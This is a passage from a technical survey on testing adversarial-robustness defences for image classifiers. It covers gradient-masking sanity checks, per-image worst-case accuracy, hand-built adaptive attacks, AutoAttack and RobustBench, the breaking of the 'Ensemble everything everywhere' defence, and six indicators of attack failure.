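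One ensemble defence shows both the value and the limits of this check. The original evaluation used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, and reported 48% accuracy. With steps three times as large, accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250, after which more steps made no difference. The attack had converged from its starting point, but the images still classified correctly were not robust. Running the attack three times per image reduced accuracy to 7%, and adding a different kind of attack eventually reduced it to zero.

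If a defence makes random choices, the evaluator should fix them to a single value, so that the defence behaves like an ordinary network, and attack again. If the attack still fails, something other than randomness stopped it, and the attack probably needs repair. If it succeeds, the evaluator can restore the randomness gradually and measure how the success rate falls. Each adversarial digit fooled the generative defence about 90% of the time. With the random numbers fixed, the success rate rose to 100%, so the remaining failures came from the model's randomness.

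An attack should also succeed once the evaluator removes the defence. If it fails, some other component may be obstructing it, or the classifier itself may be somewhat robust. ME-Net, another defence examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, randomly discards many of an image's pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. While looking for bugs in their own code, the attackers removed this step and attacked the classifier alone, but could not reduce its accuracy below 10%. They concluded that training on reconstructed images had made the network slightly robust.

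Finally, a new attack should break models that are known to be weak. It is easy to design an attack that would fail against any model, so its failure against a new defence isn't evidence of robustness unless it has succeeded elsewhere. Evaluators can try it on defences already broken by others, or on a model they have deliberately weakened. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) later developed this idea into a test that plants adversarial examples in a modified copy of the defended model. Successful attacks need checking too. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) recommends saving the altered images to disk and using a separate program to test them against the original defence and data.

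### Reading a faulty results table

Suppose the inventors of a defence report these results for CIFAR-10, with colour values from 0 to 1:

| Attack on the defended model | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 91% |
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 0.03 | 62% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.03 | 71% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 0.03 | 66% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.06 | 74% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.5 | 48% |
| Transfer from the undefended network | 0.03 | 55% |
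| Random noise, 10,000 tries per image | 0.03 | 83% |

They add that 20 steps of PGD reduce the undefended network to 0%. The results fail five tests:

- One step leaves 62% accuracy and twenty steps leave 71%, so the iterative attack is doing worse than the one-step attack.
- Going from 20 to 40 steps lowers accuracy by five points, so the attack has not converged.
- Doubling the budget to 0.06 raises accuracy from 71% to 74%.
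- With a budget of 0.5, the model is right 48% of the time, although guessing among ten classes would give 10%.
- The transfer attack, which uses no gradients from the defended model, beats every attack that does.

The defence passes the noise test because PGD does better than noise. PGD also works on the undefended network, so its code is not broken, and the problem comes from how the attack interacts with the defence. Together with the success of the transfer attack, this points to gradient masking.

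A reader can also correct some of the figures without running anything. Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.03 is at most 55%, the lowest figure in the table for that budget. The adversarial images that succeeded at 0.03 also fit within a budget of 0.06, so the 74% in the 0.06 row should be 55% or less, though the table doesn't show how much less.

Published tables can look worse than this one. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, examined SABRE, a defence that processes each input before classifying it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, had accepted the SABRE paper for 2024. SABRE's inventors reported about 93% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy was 83.57% without any attack, 91.21% under the fast gradient sign attack and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD, so attacking the model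 seemed to improve its accuracy. Their evaluation included no gradient-free attacks, random noise or tests with parts of the defence removed. When Carlini gave the language model GPT-4 the checklist and screenshots of the paper, it identified both the result at 0.5 and the improvement under attack as problems.

One line of the evaluation code was responsible. It used BPDA to approximate the gradient of SABRE's processing step, although that step already had a useful gradient. Without that line, and with 100 attack steps, accuracy on MNIST fell to 0%. Three revised versions followed, and Carlini defeated each with a similarly small change. On the last version, PGD raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of its steps, and accuracy fell to 4%.

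### Counting the worst case image by image

Evaluators who run several attacks have to combine the results image by image. Suppose a model classifies ten unaltered images correctly. Attack A makes it misclassify images 1 and 2, and attack B makes it misclassify images 3 and 4. Accuracy is 80% under either attack alone, but an attacker can choose between them for each image and break four of the ten, so robust accuracy is at most 60%.

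Let *c(a, x)* be 1 if the model is right about image *x* after attack *a*, and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{a} c(a,x_i)}_{\text{per image: } 60\%} \;\le\; \underbrace{\min_{a}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(a,x_i)}_{\text{best single attack: } 80\%}$$

In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to report the per-image figure, as Athalye and colleagues had done, but concede that in practice the best single attack often gives nearly the same result.

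Averaging over attacks is worse than reporting the best one. If the evaluators add an attack C that never succeeds, the average accuracy rises from 80% to 87% although the model has not changed, while the per-image figure stays at 60%. DEEPSEC averaged in this way, even across different distance measures. Carlini pointed out that its scores describe an attacker who picks a distance measure at random and then an attack at random. On these scores, a defence called NAT came out best on CIFAR-10, although earlier attacks had left it less accurate than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues at every distance.

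Per-image results also make the other tests more sensitive. Suppose A is a white-box attack and B is a transfer attack. Their totals are equal, so a summary table shows little cause for concern, but the list of broken images shows that the white-box attack missed two images for which adversarial examples exist. Carlini and colleagues suggest examining such images to see what they have in common and why the white-box attack failed on them.

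### What a pass leaves open

Carlini and colleagues begin the list with an instruction not to follow it mindlessly, and they warn that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect that some completely ineffective defences would satisfy every recommendation, and note that some of the strongest known defences, including that of Mądry and colleagues, do not satisfy them all.

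A failed test usually means that an attack has missed adversarial examples, but the defence may still be fairly good. A passed test is harder to interpret, because the tests compare attacks only with one another or with limits that hold for any model, not with the model's true robust accuracy. If all the attacks share a mistake, they can rank in the expected order and still all overstate robustness.

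The tests easily miss a poorly chosen objective, since more steps then only make the attack better at doing the wrong thing. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* found no clear warning signs in the evaluation of a detector called "The Odds are Odd", partly because that evaluation reported little beyond detection rates. The detector adds noise to an image and checks whether the logits shift. It caught PGD, which makes the model unusually confident, and attacks that look for the smallest possible change, which stop so close to the boundary between classes that noise often changes the answer. The successful attack instead imitated the logits of an ordinary image from another class. Once the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of the attack images, compared with a claimed detection rate of 71%.

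Another defence in the study trained a separate detector for each class on adversarial examples. Its inventors had designed their own attack for it and, according to the study, "seemed to have done everything right". But the inventors' attack wasted part of its budget trying to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, when only the detector for the predicted class mattered. An attack that targeted one class at a time reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

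The attackers then applied the checklist to their own work. Doubling the steps to 200 and starting from ten random points lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point. They took this result, and the simplicity of both the defence and the attack, as reasons to think their figure was close to the truth. They also counted the defence's interpretability in its favour, since robust models are often easy for people to interpret. That reason is weaker than it looked in 2020, because *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* describes a model whose gradients look meaningful to people but which has very little robustness.

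### Randomness and gradient-free attacks

Gradient-free attacks are the main check for gradient masking, but they can fail too. Many of them compare the model's outputs at nearby points, and if the model makes new random choices for each query, much of the difference may be noise. Suppose a small change to the input shifts the loss by 0.001, while the random choices shift the difference between two readings by about 0.05. Averaging over *n* pairs of readings reduces the noise by a factor of √*n*, so the attacker needs about 2,500 pairs at every step to make the noise as small as the signal.

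The gradient-free attack then does worse than the gradient attack, which is the expected result on the checklist, so the defence passes. Carlini and colleagues named randomised models as the most common cause of failure in gradient-free attacks. ME-Net's inventors had reported that it resisted two such attacks. When other researchers averaged the gradient over 40 random choices at each step, the model's accuracy fell from 35% to 15%.

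Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, deliberately built models that exploit this gap. They placed a noise-removing network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained it very briefly. A 50-step PGD attack lowered accuracy by only a few points, but an attack designed for the model succeeded nearly every time. Black-box attacks partly worked, so the comparison with white-box attacks could still have exposed the masking. They then combined three such models and randomly chose one to answer each query. This also easily defeated the black-box attacks. One version, built on adversarially trained classifiers, had 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard attack suite, but 18.2% under an attack designed for it.

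Fixing the random choice to one of the three models would let the black-box attacks work again, so an evaluator who also ran that test would have a good chance of noticing the problem. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, go further and advise defenders to avoid randomness where they can. They found that making a defence deterministic makes it easier to evaluate and does not weaken it if it is truly robust.

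### Whether later papers followed the list

Evaluations improved between 2017 and 2020. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors and found that most of the papers proposing them followed none of their basic recommendations, such as using a strong attack and testing on more than MNIST. The inventors of seven detectors did not release their code, even on request. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The inventors of all thirteen defences in that study released their code or supplied it on request.

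Papers also began to cite the checklist. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, used it in their guidance for defenders and reviewers. A revised version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers it item by item in an appendix, and reports a transfer attack, a random search and an attack built for the defence. Some answers lack detail. Under "State a precise threat model", for example, the appendix mostly lists features the defence lacks, such as a detector or masked gradients, and does not give the attacker's goal or budget.

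Researchers adopted the sanity tests less consistently than adaptive attacks. k-Winners Take All, a 2020 defence, did not plot accuracy against perturbation budget and ran its attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without repeating them. Mixup Inference, from the same year, reported about 57% accuracy under its adaptive attack and 63% under one that ignored the defence. The gap should normally be much larger. A stronger adaptive attack later reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence. In 2024, SABRE's reviewers accepted results that the checklist lists as impossible.

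None of this shows what share of papers run the tests, because attackers tend to re-examine the defences that interest them. The literature is also very large, with 13,697 entries in Carlini's public list of papers on adversarial examples when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

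## 2020 to 2026: hand-built attacks and standard attack suites for image classifiers

By 2020 most researchers who proposed defences for image classifiers were trying adaptive attacks, but many still reported far more robustness than their defences had. To address this, one paper that year showed researchers how to build better attacks by hand, and another introduced a fixed set of attacks that runs the same way on every model.

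### Thirteen defences attacked by hand

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry attacked thirteen defences from recent leading machine-learning conferences and greatly reduced the robustness of every one. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas and reported on all of them. Many of the defences' inventors had tested their work with an attack designed for an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

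For each defence, the attackers read the paper and the code, listed reasons why the original evaluation might have been inadequate, and tested these guesses in small experiments. They then wrote a loss function for the attack, chose a way to optimise it, and revised both as they learned from each attempt. They also described failed attempts, because earlier papers had usually shown only the final attack and not the steps that led to it.

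The researchers kept their attacks as simple as possible and, where they could, attacked the whole defence at once. For example, one defence compressed each image with a Fourier transform before classifying it. Its inventors had tested it by making adversarial examples for the classifier alone and then compressing them. They claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST even if an attacker changed 55 pixels, although changing 25 is enough to make people see a different digit. The researchers rewrote the compression step so that gradients could pass through it, then ran an existing attack on the complete defence. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about as many as for an undefended network.

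An attack's loss also has to be a good proxy for success. In several of the original evaluations it was not, so the attack could have failed even if the optimiser had always found the highest possible loss.

The k-Winners Take All defence shows why the choice of optimiser matters. After each layer of the network, it keeps only the largest outputs (one in ten in the version tested) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are the largest, so the network's scores jump. Its inventors intended these jumps to make gradients useless to an attacker. Against attacks with a budget of 8, they reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary version and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one.

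Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted how the scores changed close to an image and found plateaus separated by sudden jumps. A gradient gives the slope of one plateau but does not show where the next one lies, so they estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations at each step. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary version and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one, which meant the defence had cancelled out the benefit of adversarial training.

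Another defence replaced the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the right class a low probability. It assigns each class a fixed point in feature space and trains the network to place images near the point for their class. The network then predicts the class whose point is nearest. The inventors tested the defence with attacks on the cross-entropy loss, using the negative distances to these points as logits. The largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, an extreme gap like those in distilled networks.

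Dividing the logits by a constant, as Carlini and Wagner had done with defensive distillation, reduced accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The attackers then stopped using cross-entropy and instead moved each image's features directly towards the point for another class, trying every class in turn. Accuracy fell below 0.5% with a budget of 0.031, or about 8 on a 0 to 255 scale.

The thirteen attacks used only known techniques, but no single strategy would have worked against every defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Other researchers have since tested this claim with AI agents.

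### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, started from the same problem. They observed that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 checklist could produce poor evaluations, and blamed the lack of a procedure that worked without new settings for every defence. Their answer was AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks:

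- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises cross-entropy.
- **Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a new loss, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn. For CIFAR-10, that is all of them.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that makes the model prefer a given wrong class. It succeeds if that change is within the budget.
- **Square Attack** uses random search and the model's scores, with up to 5,000 queries per image. It needs no gradients, so it may work where the other three fail.

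AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds, which is the per-image worst case that the checklist recommends.

Ordinary PGD needs a step size, and a poor choice can make a model look robust. APGD adjusts the step size as it runs, so that it explores widely at first and makes small refinements later. It starts with steps of twice the budget (16 for a budget of 8), which is enough to move a colour value across its whole permitted range. In a 100-step run, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss (fewer than 17 of 22 at the first check), or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and that check left the step size unchanged. After each reduction, it returns to the best image found so far.

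The suite needs no tuning because this rule, the number of steps and all other settings stay the same for every model.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The new loss is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. Let *z_y* be the logit of the correct class, and let *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ be the largest and third-largest logits. Then

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

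If a model gives three classes the logits 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. If the attack changes the logits to 3, 5 and 1, the loss becomes +0.5. The loss is positive only when a wrong class has the highest logit.

Multiplying the original logits by 100 doesn't change the model's answers. The loss is −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100), which is still −0.5, and its gradient is also unchanged.

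Cross-entropy behaves differently. If *pᵢ* is the probability the model assigns to class *i*, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

With logits of 5, 3 and 1, the correct class has a probability of about 0.87, so the first factor is −0.13 and the attack has a direction to follow. With logits of 500, 300 and 100, the computer rounds the probabilities to 1, 0 and 0, as it did with defensive distillation. Every term in the gradient is then zero, so PGD's steps don't change the image.

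The targeted version replaces the highest wrong logit with the target class's logit. This requires a different denominator, because if the target were the third-ranked class, the numerator and denominator would be equal and the loss would always be −1. Croce and Hein therefore subtract the average of the third and fourth logits in the denominator instead.

Across 43 models, the best fixed-step version of PGD left the models with an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR. Automatic step sizes lowered these figures to 54.00% and 48.53%. Changing the loss therefore lowered accuracy more than changing the step size.

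### How the suite compared with attacks built by hand

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models. It found lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. For the exception, the original result was 0.03 points lower and came from running PGD 180 times per image, with 200 steps per run. Targeted APGD-DLR was the most reliable of the four attacks. It was never more than 12 points behind the best of them, while each of the other three was at least 59 points behind on some model.

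Both 2020 papers tested the defence that assigns each class a point. On one of its networks, accuracy fell only from 93.52% on clean images to 89.48% under APGD-CE. Targeted APGD-DLR, another of the attacks in AutoAttack, reduced accuracy to zero without being adapted to the defence. Tramèr and colleagues had achieved the same result by studying the defence.

AutoAttack did less well against k-Winners Take All. It reduced one network's accuracy from the reported 52.4% to 18.5%, whereas the hand-built attack left another network with the same defence at 0.16%. A fixed suite can show that a claim is badly wrong and still overstate the robustness that remains. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not present it as the ultimate attack.

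### RobustBench and the defences it excludes

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used AutoAttack as the basis of *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that compares models under the same conditions. Its main budgets are 8 for the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. The maintainers run the attacks themselves. They also publish the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained with another attack, because they regard standard and adaptive attacks as complementary.

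They exclude three kinds of defence, for which they know of no reliable standard test:

- Some defences have gradients that are zero almost everywhere, for example because they round their inputs. An attacker can use BPDA, but has to find a suitable approximation for each defence.
- Others make random choices, which weaken standard attacks. The same image may also get different answers on different runs, so robust accuracy needs another definition.
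- Others solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Computing gradients through all its steps is difficult or very expensive.

These exclusions closely match the three kinds of obfuscated gradients described in 2018. Croce and colleagues admit that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, but prefer reliable results for some defences to inflated results for all. High accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore only weak evidence that an excluded defence is robust.

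AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for defences that meet the entry rules. k-Winners Take All met them, but Square Attack reduced its accuracy to more than ten points below the level reached by the gradient attacks. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered the defence's accuracy under the full suite from 18.5% to 7.4%. AutoAttack now gives a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the other attacks have run.

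The warning does not always appear when a score is unreliable. MeanSparse, a 2024 defence, makes an adversarially trained network's inner features sparser by adding an operation to the network. In April 2026 RobustBench listed three MeanSparse models that scored higher than the original networks under AutoAttack but lower when attacked with APGD and BPDA. The leaderboard did not mark their AutoAttack scores as potentially unreliable.

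| Model with MeanSparse added | Original network, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest CIFAR-10 model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Another CIFAR-10 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 model | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

AutoAttack had measured a 1.57-point gain for MeanSparse, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, but the gain was smaller than AutoAttack's error on this defence.

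### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A much larger error emerged in 2024. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere", which makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and classifies them together. It obtains predictions from several layers of the network and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. The rule first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that its top-scoring class has a score of zero. For each class, it then subtracts the highest score from any layer. Finally, it uses the third-highest result for each class, so that one very confident layer cannot decide the answer.

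The inventors claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* used their released code, which gave 62% on CIFAR-10 because the largest models were not public. The attackers improved PGD step by step, with a budget of 8:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
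| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Also replace CrossMax with an average while computing the attack | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also average over the defence's random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also use more steps, more random samples and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax made the largest difference on CIFAR-10. The attackers computed adversarial examples on a copy of the model that averaged the layers' scores instead, then tested them on the real defence. These examples worked better than those computed on the defence itself, because CrossMax masked the gradients.

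Schlarmann, Croce and Hein independently broke the same defence by adapting APGD, the search method in AutoAttack. They averaged over 100 random choices, replaced CrossMax and let the attack exceed the budget in its early stages. Their attack reduced accuracy to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. Taking the better of the two attacks for each image reduced it further, to 10.9% and 13.6%.

These figures come from only 100 test images per dataset, so they are uncertain by several percentage points, far too little to explain the gap between 62% and 11%. In the first version of the report, the attackers ran several attacks in succession and mistakenly measured each one's budget from the previous result instead of from the original image, which allowed changes up to ten times too large. Fort found the error, and the figures above are the corrected ones.

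The defence makes random choices, so RobustBench's rules would have excluded it. The original attack also passed only 60% of cases in Zimmermann and colleagues' 2022 test, which uses planted adversarial examples. The defence's inventors had evidence that appeared to support their claim, including gradients that looked meaningful to people, but AutoAttack was not a reliable test for this kind of model.

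Diffusion-based purification, another group of randomised defences, uses an image generator to clean each input before classification. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of research on robustness testing, reports that the apparent robustness of these defences collapsed when attackers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the random choices.

### Graph networks

Research on other kinds of model was slower to adopt adaptive attacks. A graph neural network classifies items using the links between them, such as citations between papers, so an attacker adds or removes links instead of changing pixels. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) found that almost nobody had tested defences for these networks with adaptive attacks.

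The study built attacks for seven popular defences, which repair the graph or change the network's design or training. The attacker altered the graph before training in some tests and only afterwards in others. Some attacks targeted particular items, while others tried to lower accuracy across the whole graph. All seven defences were less robust than their inventors had reported, and some did worse than an undefended network.

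The researchers also collected the altered graphs produced by their attacks as a first test for new defences. Failure on these graphs shows that a model is not robust, but a model that passes should still be tested with an attack designed for it. Croce and Hein had proposed the same limited role for AutoAttack.

### Current scores and slightly stronger attacks

AutoAttack is still the usual test for image classifiers. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) says researchers widely consider it the most reliable benchmark, and *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used leaderboard.

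In April 2026 the best robust accuracy listed for CIFAR-10 was 73.71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained that network with 300 million synthetic images, as they describe in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% on the same test. Both networks use adversarial training, but the newer one used far more data and computing power. The best result on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, was 42.66%, after another attack had lowered the leading network's AutoAttack score by 0.01 points. *VanillaBench* finds that recent robust models have come closer to the ordinary accuracy of undefended ones, but a substantial gap remains, especially on CIFAR-100.

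Newer attacks have lowered these scores only slightly. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used a program to choose how to combine AutoAttack's components. In *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025), Pan, Wu and colleagues used a single attack that repeatedly lets changes exceed the budget for a few steps, which may lead the search out of a local maximum. The attack cuts every candidate change back to the permitted size before testing it.

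This attack did better than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 models from RobustBench. The leading CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack and 73.59% under the new attack, and the difference on most other models was also around 0.1 points. One of the largest differences was on an ensemble, whose accuracy fell from 68.06% to 67.35%. The improvement was not due to luck alone. On one network, the new attack broke 18 images that AutoAttack had missed. Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack on these images with 100 different random seeds, and it failed on ten of the images every time.

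The new attack improves on AutoAttack much more in computing time than in how far it lowers accuracy. AutoAttack takes about 115 hours to test the leading network on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor. On average, the new attack ran the models about one thirty-eighth as often as AutoAttack and needed about one-sixteenth as many gradient computations.

The close agreement suggests, but does not prove, that AutoAttack gives good estimates for adversarially trained networks that meet RobustBench's rules. Both methods rely heavily on gradients, so they may miss the same adversarial examples.

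### Curves instead of a single budget

Even with a more precise attack, the ranking of models can depend on the chosen budget. Suppose model A has 70% robust accuracy at a budget of 8 and 40% at 12, while model B has 66% and 50%. A leaderboard would rank A first at a budget of 8 and B first at 12. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) therefore reports results for budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

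Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, propose drawing the whole curve. They use attacks that look for the smallest successful change to each image. If *dᵢ* is the size of that change for image *i*, then accuracy with a budget of ε is

$$A(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,d_i > \varepsilon\,]$$

Suppose the smallest changes found for five images are 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12, where 0 means the model was wrong from the start. One search per image is then enough to calculate that accuracy is 60% with a budget of 4, 40% with 8 and 20% with 10.

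Scionis and colleagues draw such curves for the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances, and also for ℓ0, which counts how many values changed, and ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of the changes. For each budget, they record the best robustness achieved by any model in the comparison, then rank defences by how far they fall below this level across the curve. They also choose small groups of attacks that nearly match the full collection's result with a limited number of queries. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, these groups matched or exceeded AutoAttack against most defences. Even the full collection gives only an upper bound on robustness.

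The choice of distance can matter more than the attack. Talluri reports a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness when leading CIFAR-10 models are tested against several kinds of change. MultiRobustBench, an earlier comparison that Talluri summarises, tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing.

### Images that people misread too

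All these scores rest on the assumption that a change within the budget does not alter the image's true category. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this assumption on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three of the researchers and the language model GPT-4 classified the altered images. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid.

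Some of the invalid images no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of them, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For example, one attack changed a picture of a horse so much that people disagreed with the label "horse". Marking the network wrong for such a picture penalises it for an answer a person might give.

Without the 727 images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The researchers estimate that people would score 90.46% on the full set of altered images, assuming they correctly classify every image the network got right. The team projects that adversarial training would level off close to that score, at 90%, even with unlimited data and computing power. They also project that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern AI processors.

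The human estimate is rough because all three judges belonged to the research team and the pictures were only 32 pixels wide. Which images are invalid also depends on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made to fool robust networks were more likely to fool people than images made to fool ordinary networks. As networks become more robust, more of their apparent errors may come from images whose category has changed.

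The 727 images are still 7.3% of the test set, whereas Pan and colleagues' attack lowered the same network's score by only 0.12 points. Removing these images may make the network look more robust than it is, because a different change to them within the budget might fool it and leave the object recognisable.

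## 2021 and 2022: tests that check the attack itself

Running a hand-built attack or a standard suite does not by itself show that the attack was strong enough for the defence. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues suggested that evaluators ask whether their attack would have found adversarial examples if the model had them. In 2021 and 2022, two groups turned this question into tests. One group monitored the attack as it ran, and the other planted an adversarial example in the model to see whether the attack would find one.

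Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defence to a mathematical theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A reader can reject a proof by finding an error in it, without showing that the theorem is false. Critics of a defence have usually had to produce adversarial examples that defeat it, which takes much more work. If they could show that the attack used in the evaluation was too weak, they could reject the evaluation without settling whether the defence works.

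The older comparisons between attacks do not always reveal a weak attack. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examined Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside a network. The defence passed all five checks derived from the 2018 warning signs, yet its robustness came mainly from obfuscated gradients. The paper recommends adding an attack that averages over the noise.

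### Six ways for an attack to fail

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, broke a gradient attack down into its steps. The attacker chooses a starting image and a model on which to compute gradients, updates the image repeatedly, and returns a result. They listed six failures that can occur along the way, with an automatic check and a repair for each:

| Failure | What the check looks for | Repair |
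|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Approximate the troublesome step (BPDA) |
| Unstable loss | The loss varies by 10% or more very close to the image | Average over many random samples |
| Discarded success | The final image is not adversarial, but an earlier one was | Return the best image found |
| Stopping too early | At least 1% of the progress came in the last ten steps | Use more steps or a larger step size |
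| Ignoring part of the defence | The image fools a simplified model but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
| Getting stuck | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

To check for an unstable loss, the evaluator measures the loss *L*₀ at the image and the losses *L*₁ to *L*ₛ at *s* random points within a distance of 0.001. The variability is

$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

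Pintor and colleagues used 100 nearby points. If the loss is 2.0 at the image and differs by 0.3 on average at those points, the variability is 15% and the check raises a flag. In their experiments, the variability averaged 41% for k-Winners Take All, the defence that keeps only each layer's largest outputs, and 0.06% for an adversarially trained network. Any threshold between 10% and 30% would have separated the stable models from the unstable ones.

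The check for stopping too early tracks the best loss so far, which never gets worse as the attack runs. If an attack improves the loss by 4.0 in total and 0.2 of that comes in the last ten steps, those steps account for 5% of the improvement, and the evaluator should run the attack for longer.

The discarded successes came from a bug that nobody had described before. PGD can produce an image that fools the model at step 30 but end at step 50 with one that the model classifies correctly. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries (CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks) returned only the last image, so an evaluator would have counted this attack as a failure. In the original evaluation of k-Winners Take All, the bug affected 23% of the images.

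The order of the checks saves computing time. The evaluator first looks for missing gradients and an unstable loss on about ten images, since either fault would make a full run useless. After fixing any such faults, the evaluator runs the attack on every image and checks for discarded successes, early stopping and ignored components. If the attack still fails and no check explains why, the evaluator tries an unlimited budget on a few images. A program can run all six checks, but a person usually has to design the new loss or the attack on the whole defence.

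### What the six checks found

Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to more than 15 models for images, malware and sound. They repeated the original evaluations of seven defences for image classifiers on 100 images each, then repaired the attacks:

| Defence | Failures in the original evaluation | Original accuracy | Accuracy after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | No usable gradient, stuck | 95% | 1% |
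| k-Winners Take All | Unstable loss, discarded success, stopped early, stuck | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable loss, discarded success, stopped early | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Stopped early, stuck | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (a detector) | Stopped early, stuck | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | No usable gradient, ignored the compression | 74% | 1% |
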